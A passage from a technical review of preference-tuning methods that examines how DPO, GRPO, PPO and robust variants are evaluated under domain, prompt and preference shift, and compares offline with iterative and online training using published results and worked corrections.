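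Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. Over three seeds, the model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two sets of new repairs. Replacing the never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved gave no such gain. Never-solved tasks give GRPO no signal, so most of the harmful labels came from tasks that the model sometimes solved. Such tasks should also be the main source of harmful labels in preference pairs built from a checker's verdicts. Before training or testing, an evaluator should examine rejected attempts from tasks with mixed results, and run extra tests on a sample of those that passed.

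## Testing under a change of domain, prompts or preferences

A model often receives prompts that its training data didn't cover, from users who didn't help label that data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use a distribution shift. The term covers several different changes, and testing a model under one reveals little about how it handles the others.

| What changes | What stays the same | How to build the test |
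|---|---|---|
| Domain | The kind of task | Take preference labels from one domain only, then test on new prompts from both |
| Prompts within a domain | The domain and the standard of quality | Hold out whole topics or later dates, or reword prompts without changing what a good answer is |
| Preferences | The prompts and answers | Relabel the same pairs by another standard, or reverse a known share of the training labels |
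| People | The prompts, the answers and the question put to labellers | Have a second group label the same pairs, with several people per pair |

Noisier preferences and different preferences need separate tests. If the training labels contain random errors, the right answers haven't changed, so the test labels should stay clean and a good method should lose little. Under a new standard, such as brevity instead of detail, a model that has never seen the standard has to lose something. Suppose it ranks a share $a$ of pairs correctly under the old standard, and the new one reverses a share $f$ of the labels, regardless of which pairs the model had right. Its new accuracy is

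$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f.$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, accuracy falls to 82% even if nothing is wrong with the training method. An evaluator should report $f$, because a small drop may only mean that the two standards rarely disagree.

Comparing disagreement between groups with disagreement within them shows how much preferences shift when the people change. If two members of the same group agree on 70% of response pairs and members of different groups agree on 69%, there is hardly any shift to test. If the groups differ, each needs its own score, because an average can hide a method's failure on the smaller group.

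Switching from one real dataset to another often changes several things at once. For example, moving from an engineering forum to a cooking forum changes the questions, the style of the answers and the people who vote on them.

### Six training methods and three changes of domain

In an early study of this problem, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF with PPO generalised to new inputs better than SFT, especially when those inputs differed more from the training data. RLHF also made the model's answers much less varied.

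Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, extended the comparison to six methods: SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. They trained two pretrained models, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, and tested three moves from a source domain to a target domain:

- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of CNN/DailyMail news articles, the same move as in the original DPO experiments
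- from questions on the Reddit forum AskEngineers to questions on AskCulinary
- from harmful requests about cybercrime to requests about violence and physical harm.

Human preference labels came only from the source domain. The SFT stage used source data, target data or a mixture. In another condition, a larger model generated synthetic preference pairs for the target domain.

GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one, and each forum answer with the reply that people had preferred, showing each pair in random order. For the harmful requests, the score was the share of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe, so a useless answer can pass.

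The team checked the judge on the forum questions by having three volunteers per forum label 60 pairs of answers. On engineering, the judge agreed with individual volunteers 62% to 78% of the time, and the volunteers agreed with each other 69% of the time. On cooking, the figures were 62% to 80% and 77%. With 60 pairs, the margin of error on each figure is about 12 points, and wider once ties are excluded. The team didn't check the judge on news summaries, which most of the study's conclusions are based on.

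### Correcting the generalisation gap

Karouzos and colleagues summarise transfer with the generalisation gap, which is the source score minus the target score. Their own results for Llama on summarisation show a serious weakness in this measure. The table gives win rates in per cent for models whose human-written training data all came from Reddit. The last two columns show the gain over the pretrained model.

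| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on Reddit | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | | |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 14.6 | 20.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 44.9 | 42.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 30.0 | 36.1 | 35.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 17.6 | 42.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | −0.7 | 43.7 |

SFT on Reddit data improved Llama's score more on news than on Reddit. The news score rose by 20.1 points, from 15.96 to 36.07, while the Reddit score rose by 14.6, from 44.97 to 59.57. The gap between the two narrowed from 29.0 points to 23.5, and what remains comes from Llama's lower starting score on news rather than from poor transfer.

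A simple correction is to subtract the baseline's gap. If $S$ and $T$ are the source and target scores, and the subscripts mark the trained model and the baseline, the corrected gap is

$$(S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{base}}) - (T_{\text{trained}} - T_{\text{base}}).$$

For SFT this is −5.5, so the target gained more than the source. Percentage points are harder to gain at some levels than at others, so the calculation is worth repeating in log-odds. SFT still gains more on news (1.09) than on the source (0.59).

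The raw gap is even more misleading for comparing methods. DPO and GRPO score almost the same on news, at 58.1 and 58.8, but DPO's gap is 31.8 and GRPO's is 3.8 because DPO scores 27 points higher on Reddit. Karouzos and colleagues cite this difference as part of their evidence that offline methods over-specialise, but a higher Reddit score is not a fault. PPO has the smallest gap of all because it lost most of what SFT had taught the model about Reddit posts. The researchers recognise this and attribute it partly to PPO's unstable training.

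The general claim doesn't hold with other SFT data either. When the SFT stage mixed Reddit and news data, DPO beat GRPO on news with both Llama (68.5 against 60.7) and Olmo (66.9 against 55.9), although DPO's raw gap was larger each time. When the SFT data came only from news, GRPO did better with Llama and DPO did better with Olmo. With Olmo, DPO on Reddit preferences had a gap within a point of zero unless the SFT data included news.

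The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. Relative to the SFT model instead of the pretrained one, DPO gained 30.3 points on Reddit and 22.0 on news, while GRPO gained 3.0 and 22.7. So DPO's preference stage did favour Reddit somewhat. The pretrained baseline is suited to evaluating the whole pipeline, and the SFT baseline to evaluating the preference stage alone. An evaluator should publish the source and target scores for every stage, so that readers can calculate the gains from either baseline. They should also include a model trained on target labels to show how much improvement was still possible.

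Small differences in these results deserve little weight, since the paper reports no spread over seeds and only one learning rate per method for each model. The runs may also be unstable, since SFT on news alone scored 54.9 on news, but SFT on Reddit and then on news scored 35.2. The paper attributes the lower score to late training on news eroding the model's skill at summarising, but a bad run would look the same.

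### Cooking questions and harmful requests

Scores on the forum questions barely fell from engineering to cooking, and for Llama they often rose. This is weak evidence of good transfer, because training had taught Llama little that could fail to transfer. The pretrained model already won 61.4% of comparisons on cooking, and without synthetic labels no method raised that by more than about five points.

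Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the judge also failed to account for style. A model trained on engineering answers explained the vegetables under a roasting turkey in terms of smoke, sticking and oven fires, and the judge counted this kind of answer as helpful. They therefore wrote a second judging prompt that asked for a professional culinary tone and penalised engineering jargon. With this prompt, the model trained by SFT and DPO on engineering data dropped from 61.5% to 57.6%, and the model trained by DPO on synthetic cooking data rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

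They take this as confirmation that the synthetic labels taught real knowledge of the domain's style. However, SFT on actual AskCulinary answers also lost 3.5 points under the second prompt, slightly more than SFT on engineering answers did, apparently because forum members don't write like professional chefs. The second prompt measured a style that the researchers had specified, and the larger model produced that style better than the forum's members did.

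For harmful requests too, measuring transfer requires comparing the gains over the baseline in both domains. According to the paper, refusing cybercrime requests doesn't transfer to violent ones, because SFT on cybercrime data barely raised the safety score on violence. But a weak training signal would give the same result. GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime raised Llama's score from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence, so the small gain transferred in full. KTO without an SFT stage had a much larger effect on Olmo, raising its score from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence, so nearly three quarters of the gain transferred.

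### Synthetic labels for the target domain

The largest improvements came from what the paper calls pseudo-labelling. A teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B, answered prompts from the target domain. Each pair used the teacher's answer as the chosen one and the dataset's own answer as the rejected one. On news, this gave Llama win rates of 83.4% with SFT, 83.0% with KTO, 82.4% with ORPO, 80.2% with GRPO and 78.5% with DPO. SFT does not use the rejected answers, so most of the benefit must have come from imitating the teacher.

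The teacher also answered the Reddit prompts, so that the effect of its quality could be separated from that of the domain. Training on those answers gave news win rates of only 44.2% with SFT and 62.9% with DPO, so examples from the target domain mattered more than a good teacher. Few such examples were needed, since using a tenth of the synthetic pairs changed the news scores of all four offline methods by less than 1.5 points.

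These scores are circular because training marks the human-written answer as worse than the teacher's, and the test then measures how often the judge prefers the model's answer to a human-written one. In a sample of synthetic pairs, the same judge preferred the teacher's summary to the human one 96.5% of the time. A student that copies the teacher will win whether or not readers share the judge's preferences. Human ratings of the news summaries would settle whether they do, and an unrelated judge would help.

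Synthetic labels also brought nearly all of Llama's safety scores on violent requests above 95%. Olmo scored 95.6% after SFT on the synthetic answers, but adding DPO on the synthetic pairs lowered its score to 63.1%. Its scores with KTO and ORPO stayed above 95%. The drop with DPO resembles the fall in refusals that Razin and colleagues traced to likelihood displacement, but the paper reports no log-probabilities that could confirm the cause.

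The training that improved Llama's news summaries also made them much less varied. The team sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.30 after SFT on news. After training on synthetic labels, it scored 0.07 or 0.08 with the four offline methods, 0.22 with PPO and 0.25 with GRPO. The 0.30 is the fairer baseline, since some of the variety in the 0.46 may have come from bad summaries.

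Summaries of different articles also began to sound alike. About 10% opened with "The article discusses" and then described what the author argued or advised. The teacher used this template at about the same rate, while people used it in about 0.2% of summaries. The judge is given one summary at a time, so it cannot detect the repetition.

### The implicit reward on unfamiliar data

Rafailov and colleagues asked how DPO generalises compared with a method that learns an explicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) studied part of that question in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on the same preference pairs, once with DPO and once as an ordinary reward model, and measured how often each version scored the better of two answers higher.

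On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from five other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Other datasets differ in many ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on news summaries labelled by the same people. In another they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback and replaced the answers with ones from two newer Llama models. The implicit reward did worse in both. The second result matters for iterative training because each update to the model changes the answers.

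They then ran iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the new answers. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one, up from 10.1% after offline DPO. The implicit reward's weaker generalisation probably explains some of the difference. But a model that labels its answers with its own implicit reward may also reinforce its mistakes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

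A less accurate implicit reward does not necessarily lead to worse answers. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, PPO and GRPO used an explicit reward model trained on Reddit preferences, and their news summaries were hardly better than DPO's. An inaccurate implicit reward is a bigger concern for developers who use it to label new data than for those who only use the DPO model to generate text.

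### Training for the worst case

Some variants of DPO try to prepare a model for shifts in advance. They borrow from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains on the least favourable data within some distance of the real data. The simplest example is DPO-PRO, which Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply to the labels alone:

1. Estimate the probability $q$ that people prefer the first answer in a pair, for instance from repeated votes or a reward model.
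2. Allow the true probability to lie anywhere between $q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ and $q + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, where the setting $\rho$ controls the width of the range.
3. Pick the value in that range that gives the current model the highest loss. This is always the end that most contradicts the model's own ranking.
4. Update the model as if that value were the true probability.

If $q = 0.7$, $\rho = 0.1$ and the model already prefers the first answer, DPO-PRO trains on a probability of about 0.56. This limits the model's confidence on pairs where people disagree. If a pair has a single label, $q$ is 0 or 1, so the range contains only that value and the method is identical to DPO unless the developer first softens the label.

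To test it, the researchers trained a small Phi-3 model on UltraFeedback and treated a reward model's preferences as the true ones. They mixed each true probability with its opposite, which on average reverses a chosen share of the labels. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, judged first by the reward model and then by GPT-4o mini. Dr.DPO is an earlier robust variant of DPO.

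| Training | No reversals | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

When the reward model does the scoring, the paper's figures show DPO-PRO clearly ahead only at 60% noise. At 30%, both DPO and Dr.DPO score higher, which contradicts the paper's claim that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level.

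Some arithmetic explains the pattern. Suppose 90% of people really prefer the first answer. With 30% of labels reversed, the training label becomes 0.66, which is weaker but still favours the first answer. DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ then moves it further from the truth, to 0.51, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. With 60% reversed, the label is 0.42, so DPO learns the wrong preference. DPO-PRO's range includes 0.5, so its loss is lowest when the model expresses no preference, which is better than learning the wrong one. The results don't include the SFT model's score, so skipping preference training might have worked better than any of the methods at 60%.

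This test was built to match the method, in that only the labels changed and they changed at random. Real labellers tend to make the same mistakes as each other, such as favouring longer answers. However, the noise in the test was larger than DPO-PRO allows for. In the example, the true value of 0.9 lies outside the method's range at either noise level.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also tests DPO-PRO, but in a more realistic setting, using data from ARMMAN, a nonprofit that phones mothers in India with health advice. A language model had to turn an instruction, such as giving priority to young mothers, into a scoring rule for choosing whom to call. GPT-4o mini supplied the preference labels by looking at who would be called under each rule. This is hard to judge, so the labels were noisy even before anyone reversed them.

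All four settings of DPO-PRO beat DPO when the researchers scored the resulting calls against human-written rules. The best setting led by 6% without added noise and by 3% with 30% of labels reversed. Win rates from a model judge were mixed. Oddly, every method scored higher against the human-written rules after the reversals. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra noise stopped the models from fitting errors already in the labels. On a similar task in the earlier workshop paper, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama, DPO-PRO lost to DPO by 35.3% to 55.0% without added noise and won by 63.9% to 45.0% with it. The advantage is worth testing on a new project, but it is not dependable.

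#### Three shifts at once

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, guard against three kinds of shift together. For preferences, they assume that up to a share $\rho$ of the labels could be reversed. If $M$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, this adds $\rho M$ to the DPO loss whenever $M$ is positive. The loss is then lowest at

$$M = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},$$

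which is about 2.2 for $\rho = 0.1$. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point when each pair has one label. For prompts, TPO looks for a small change in the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens that makes the loss as high as possible, and trains on the changed prompt. For groups, it gives extra weight to whichever groups have the highest loss, up to a limit.

The main tests used short social-media posts labelled with emotions. A model had to continue a post from its first four tokens, and the preferred continuation was the one that scored highest on a mixture of 80% fear and 20% anger. Jian and Yang then made three changes to the test data:

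- An algorithm had sorted the posts into six clusters, whose shares in training ranged from 40% to 3%. In the test, all six had equal shares.
- At most one word in each prompt gave way to a synonym, and only if it was on a list of six, such as "happy" or "afraid".
- The mixture became 20% fear and 80% anger.

TPO's objective has a part that matches each change. The clusters are groups of texts rather than people. Swapping one word is a very mild change of prompt, and the change of preferences was mild too. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama, DPO's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 86.9%, as it would if about 2% of the labels were reversed. Most of the continuations must have ranked alike for fear and anger.

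The next table shows how often DPO and then TPO ranked test pairs correctly.

| Model | No shift | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 86.9 → 87.0 | 82.6 → 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.6 → 79.7 | 76.9 → 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.8 → 90.6 | 87.4 → 88.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.2 → 90.6 | 83.4 → 88.7 |

The correction for the generalisation gap is also useful here. If TPO protects against shifts, its lead over DPO should grow when the data shift. It does for the two Qwen models. For the two Llama models, the lead is no larger under the shifts than without them, so TPO seems to have improved training in general. Some of that improvement may come from tuning, because the search for TPO covered five extra settings with up to 640 combinations, while β and the learning rate stayed fixed. All these scores measure how well the models rank supplied answers, so they are only weak evidence of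 what the models would write.

Jian and Yang also trained on UltraFeedback, and tested the resulting models on six standard benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, TPO raised the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, from 75.4% to between 77.5% and 79.6%, depending on $\rho$. Most other scores moved by about a point or less. With the 1-billion-parameter model, Dr.DPO did best on four of the six benchmarks and TPO on two. The benchmarks are real tasks that no one designed around the method, but they test general ability rather than a change in people's preferences.

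A fairer trial would not need new data. Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Chatbot Arena votes, which differ from UltraFeedback in their prompts, answers and labellers. An evaluator could run the same test on DPO, DPO-PRO and TPO with equal tuning budgets. DPO-PRO needs soft labels, which could come from judge scores or repeated votes.

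## Comparing offline, iterative and online training

Most of the evidence so far comes from offline DPO. In iterative and online training, the model writes new answers as it learns, and a reward model or a checker labels them. This usually gives better results, but it also adds labels, computation and often a separate reward model. To measure how much the new answers themselves contribute, an evaluator has to keep those other factors the same.

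### What the runs should have in common

No comparison can match everything, and each choice of what to hold equal answers a different question.

| Held equal | Question answered |
|---|---|
| The labelled pairs, with any reward model trained only on them | Do new answers help when nobody supplies new information about preferences? |
| The number of labels from people | Is a labelling budget better spent before training or during it? |
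| The prompts, the labeller and the number of updates | Do fresh answers help when labels cost almost nothing? |
| Computing time or money | Which regime is the better buy? |
| KL divergence from the starting model | Which regime gains more from the same amount of drift? |

The result of comparing offline and iterative training can depend on which quantity the evaluator matches, such as labelled pairs or training time. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, started offline and iterative DPO from the same labelled pairs. The iterative model was better, but it took 2.67 hours to train, compared with 0.92 hours for the offline model. A developer could have tried almost three offline settings in the time the iterative run took. An evaluator who matches one quantity should therefore report the others.

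The reward model's training data is easy to overlook when comparing offline and online training. If offline DPO trains on 60,000 preference pairs and the online run uses a public reward model trained on a million other pairs, the online run uses far more preference data. Extra prompts can give the online run a similar advantage.

The number of answers generated per problem can also change a result. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with GRPO, its accuracy on MATH500 was 55.7% with four answers per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. Online DPO scored 58.7%, so its lead over GRPO ranged from 0.6 to 3 points, depending on how many answers GRPO generated.

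Online and offline runs being compared should update the reference model on the same schedule. Some online runs regularly replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, while offline DPO normally keeps the original. With a recent copy, the DPO loss stays about as steep as at the start of training, so the training signal doesn't weaken and the loss no longer keeps the model close to its starting point. KL divergence should always be measured from the starting model, because divergence from a moving reference can stay small however far the model has drifted.

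### Plotting quality against KL divergence

Comparing only the final models can be misleading because of over-optimisation, where answers usually improve for a while as a model diverges from its starting point and then get worse. Suppose an online run wins 60% of comparisons at a divergence of 15 and 50% at 40, where it stops. An offline run stops at 15 with a win rate of 48%. The final models are two points apart, but at a divergence of 15 the gap is 12 points. Plotting every checkpoint's quality against its divergence shows both gaps.

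Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, drew such curves for two regimes that differed as little as possible. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human labels and treated its verdicts as the truth. With it they relabelled the pairs in four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. Both regimes used the IPO loss:

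- Offline, a 770-million-parameter language model trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
- Online, a preference model of the same size first learned from those pairs. The language model then wrote two answers to each prompt, the preference model picked the better one, and the language model trained on the result.

Offline and online training had the same information about preferences, but online training generally won more comparisons at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The difference between the peaks was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning can't easily explain online training's advantage, since Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths offline but only one setting online, although that setting came from earlier tuning on the summarisation task.

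All the prompts came from the training set, so the curves don't show how either regime performs on new ones. KL divergence also doesn't account for the extra work of online training, where each update needs new answers and new labels. Divergences are comparable only between models with the same starting point, so a small model's curve can't be compared with a large one's.

### Five hypotheses about the gap

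Tang and colleagues then tested five possible reasons for the online advantage.

| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover a wider range of answers | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| Offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online model | Slightly better than the SFT model |
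| Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad | Compare each model's accuracy at ranking pairs with its win rate | Offline models ranked pairs better but wrote worse answers |
| Losses that contrast two answers cause the gap | Run SFT on the better answer in each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
| The models are too small | Repeat the comparison with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

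The shuffling test is the most informative. If the team had kept the saved pairs in their original order, offline training would have repeated the online run exactly. Shuffling changed only when the model saw each pair, yet most of online training's advantage disappeared. A model seems to benefit from training on the kind of answer it is currently writing. The match doesn't need to be exact, since light shuffling did no harm.

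Coverage explained more in some conditions. With SFT on the better answers, the shuffled data did about as well as online training. With larger models and the IPO loss, the gap between shuffled and online data narrowed on two of three tasks. The evidence against the coverage explanation is therefore strongest for small models trained with a contrastive loss. But a developer has to run online training to get the shuffled data, so using it saves no compute even where coverage explains online training's advantage.

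In the test of answer quality, a model trained offline on pairs of excellent answers from the final online model surprisingly remained far worse than the online model itself. Further tests suggested that the answers were too unlike the SFT model's own. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, and when neither did, a large difference in quality between the two didn't compensate. Olmo 3's success with answers from other models doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because its SFT stage had already used reasoning by related models.

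#### Better rankers, worse writers

The implicit rewards of offline models ranked 60% to 70% of pairs in the preference dataset correctly. Online models wrote better answers, even though their ranking accuracy stayed slightly below 50%. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

This makes sense given what each regime trains on. An offline model sees the same pairs throughout and can learn to rank them even while the chosen answers lose probability. Tang and colleagues saw such losses in every regime, with the largest in offline training. An online model's pairs change as the model changes, so it has little time to learn any fixed set, but each update acts on answers it might give. Accuracy on stored pairs is therefore a poor basis for comparing offline and online training.

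The result does not rule out that a language model's writing could improve if a better ranker labelled its new answers, even if making the model itself a better ranker does not help. The separate preference model used in online training was more accurate than the offline language model, ranking about 70% to 90% of its training pairs correctly.

### Refreshing the answers every few updates

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers. The starting model itself wrote the answers for the offline run, so they matched the model better than an old public dataset would have. The table shows the percentages of correct answers in mathematics.

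| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on MATH500. Refreshing the answers every 100 updates was enough to gain the rest, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did no harm. It also lets many machines generate the answers for the next 100 updates in parallel. The AMC23 scores have standard errors of about five points, so their order is weak evidence of which method is better.

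For chat, the team took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and used a public reward model to choose the best and worst answers to each. The scores below are win rates, and those for AlpacaEval are adjusted for length. Two columns in the paper's table appear to have the wrong headings, so the order here follows another table in the paper that repeats some of the scores.

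| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

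Here the offline run gained much less. With GPT-4o as the judge, it made only about a quarter of online DPO's improvement on AlpacaEval. Semi-online DPO was again close to online DPO, except on Arena-Hard, where it scored 43.0. Online DPO and GRPO each scored higher on some measures, so the choice between them mattered less than using fresh answers.

#### What else differed between the runs

The mathematics comparison varied both the training answers and the reference model. Semi-online and online DPO updated the reference model along with the model that wrote the answers, while offline DPO kept the original. Without these updates, online DPO could collapse into very short answers and lose accuracy. But the comparison did not include an offline run with the same updates, and later work found that such updates can greatly improve offline training.

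In chat, every run kept the original reference model, so that problem doesn't arise, but the runs differed in how many different answers they trained on. Training lasted up to 1,500 updates, and 32 updates covered all 1,000 prompts, so a full offline run would have gone through the same stored answers about 47 times, while online training had new ones on every pass. The team kept the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward on separate prompts, which limits the damage from repetition. Still, some of the online advantage may come from having more answers, and a larger stock of answers from the starting model might have given the same benefit.

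#### Gains on one task and losses on another

Online training on chat alone raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 32.0 to 62.8, with GPT-4o as the judge, but its MATH500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. On AlpacaEval, the trained 8-billion-parameter model beat Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 43.5, but on MATH500 the larger model scored 67.2%. An evaluator who tested only chat would have greatly overestimated the trained model.

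Mixing the two kinds of prompt in one run avoided the loss, with 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Training on chat first and then mathematics gave 54.7% and 71.9, while the reverse order gave 33.3% and 78.8. The paper doesn't give the offline chat model's mathematics score, so it's unclear whether online training does more damage than offline training or whether any strong training on this reward model would do the same.

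### Spending the same number of labels

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared offline and iterative DPO using the same number of labels. A 13-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels in place of people. Offline DPO trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 77,000 labelled pairs. The iterative version started with 25,000 pairs and used the other 52,000 labels for new answers over three rounds.

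The team also tested rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), which trains its own reward model on the 77,000 pairs, uses it to filter new answers and then runs DPO. A multi-step version repeats the process. Neither version requires more labels. The table gives the average reward on new prompts from the training dataset (Anthropic's helpfulness data) and on unfamiliar prompts from UltraFeedback. The last two columns show the gain over SFT on the preferred answers.

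| Training | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Gain, familiar | Gain, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 | | |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | 1.88 | 1.92 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 1.98 | 2.10 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 2.32 | 2.62 |
| Iterative DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 2.40 | 2.67 |

Xiong and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence and found that iterative DPO beat offline DPO on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts, with each round's curve above the one before. They conclude that iterative training is more robust to unfamiliar prompts because its reward is only 0.21 lower on them than on familiar ones, compared with 0.44 lower for offline DPO. However, the SFT model's reward falls by 0.48, so offline DPO kept its full gain over the SFT model on unfamiliar prompts. Iterative DPO's gain was larger on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, which is stronger evidence for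 iterative training.

The offline DPO baseline was strong because the team chose its checkpoint with the true reward model, which a developer wouldn't have. Length doesn't explain the result either, since the final iterative model's answers averaged 263 tokens and RSO's averaged 275. GPT-4's verdicts are less clear. On familiar prompts, it preferred iterative DPO in 42 of 100 comparisons and offline DPO in 13. On unfamiliar prompts, the paper reports a score of 0.59, but the wins and ties it lists elsewhere come to 0.52.

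The multi-step RSO result may be the most useful one for a developer. On familiar prompts, multi-step RSO achieved about 85% of iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO without any new labels. New information about preferences therefore can't be the main reason iterating helps.

Several small steps can work better than one large one because more of the sampled answers are accepted at each step. RSO tries to sample from $\pi^*$, the best model under the RLHF objective, by generating answers from the starting model and accepting each with a probability that depends on its reward. If typical answers score one point below the best and β is 0.1, the acceptance rate is about $e^{-10}$, or one answer in 22,000. With 11 intermediate targets, each slightly better than the last, the rate at every step is $e^{-10/11}$, or about 40%.

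### Why fresh answers help

One explanation is coverage. Xiong and colleagues point out that offline methods are guaranteed to find the best model only if the preference data cover the whole range of possible answers, which no dataset can do. In online training, if probability shifts to a bad answer outside the data, the model will soon write that answer and the reward model can give it a low score. On this view, timing matters as well as coverage, because the correction has to come while the model is making the mistake. This explanation fits the shuffling test better than coverage alone.

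Another explanation is that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy (a model that writes answers). Zhang and colleagues note in their 2026 study that a reward model trained on the same pairs can't contain more information about preferences than the pairs do. It may still extract more of that information than a policy does. Xiong and colleagues suspect that rewards are simpler than policies and so generalise better from limited data. Swamy and colleagues argued along similar lines in 2025, and Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, summarise their view as saying that online methods search a simpler space of policies.

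Several experiments, including those by Lin and colleagues described earlier, support the idea that explicit reward models learn better. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained models of 125 and 500 million parameters to label pairs. The models matched 64.8% of human labels on average with an explicit reward and 53.8% with DPO. The gap is much wider than the one Lin and colleagues found with larger models, so it may partly reflect how small these models were.

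#### Training both regimes on the same data

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in a controlled experiment. They used a reward model built from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the ground truth and relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data with it. For offline DPO, they trained Pythia models on those pairs. For iterative DPO, they initialised an explicit preference model from the same SFT checkpoint, trained it on the pairs, and used it to label new answers over three rounds. The optimiser, learning rate and batch size were the same throughout.

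Iterative DPO performed best. The explicit model also estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than the offline DPO model, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers. When trained on random labels instead, the DPO model memorised them completely, but the explicit model couldn't. DPO's greater flexibility may therefore make it more likely to fit noise.

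If the explicit model is the important part, an offline method should be able to use it without writing new answers. The team built one called DP3O. It keeps the original pairs but replaces each hard label with a mixture:

$$\text{target} = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p,$$

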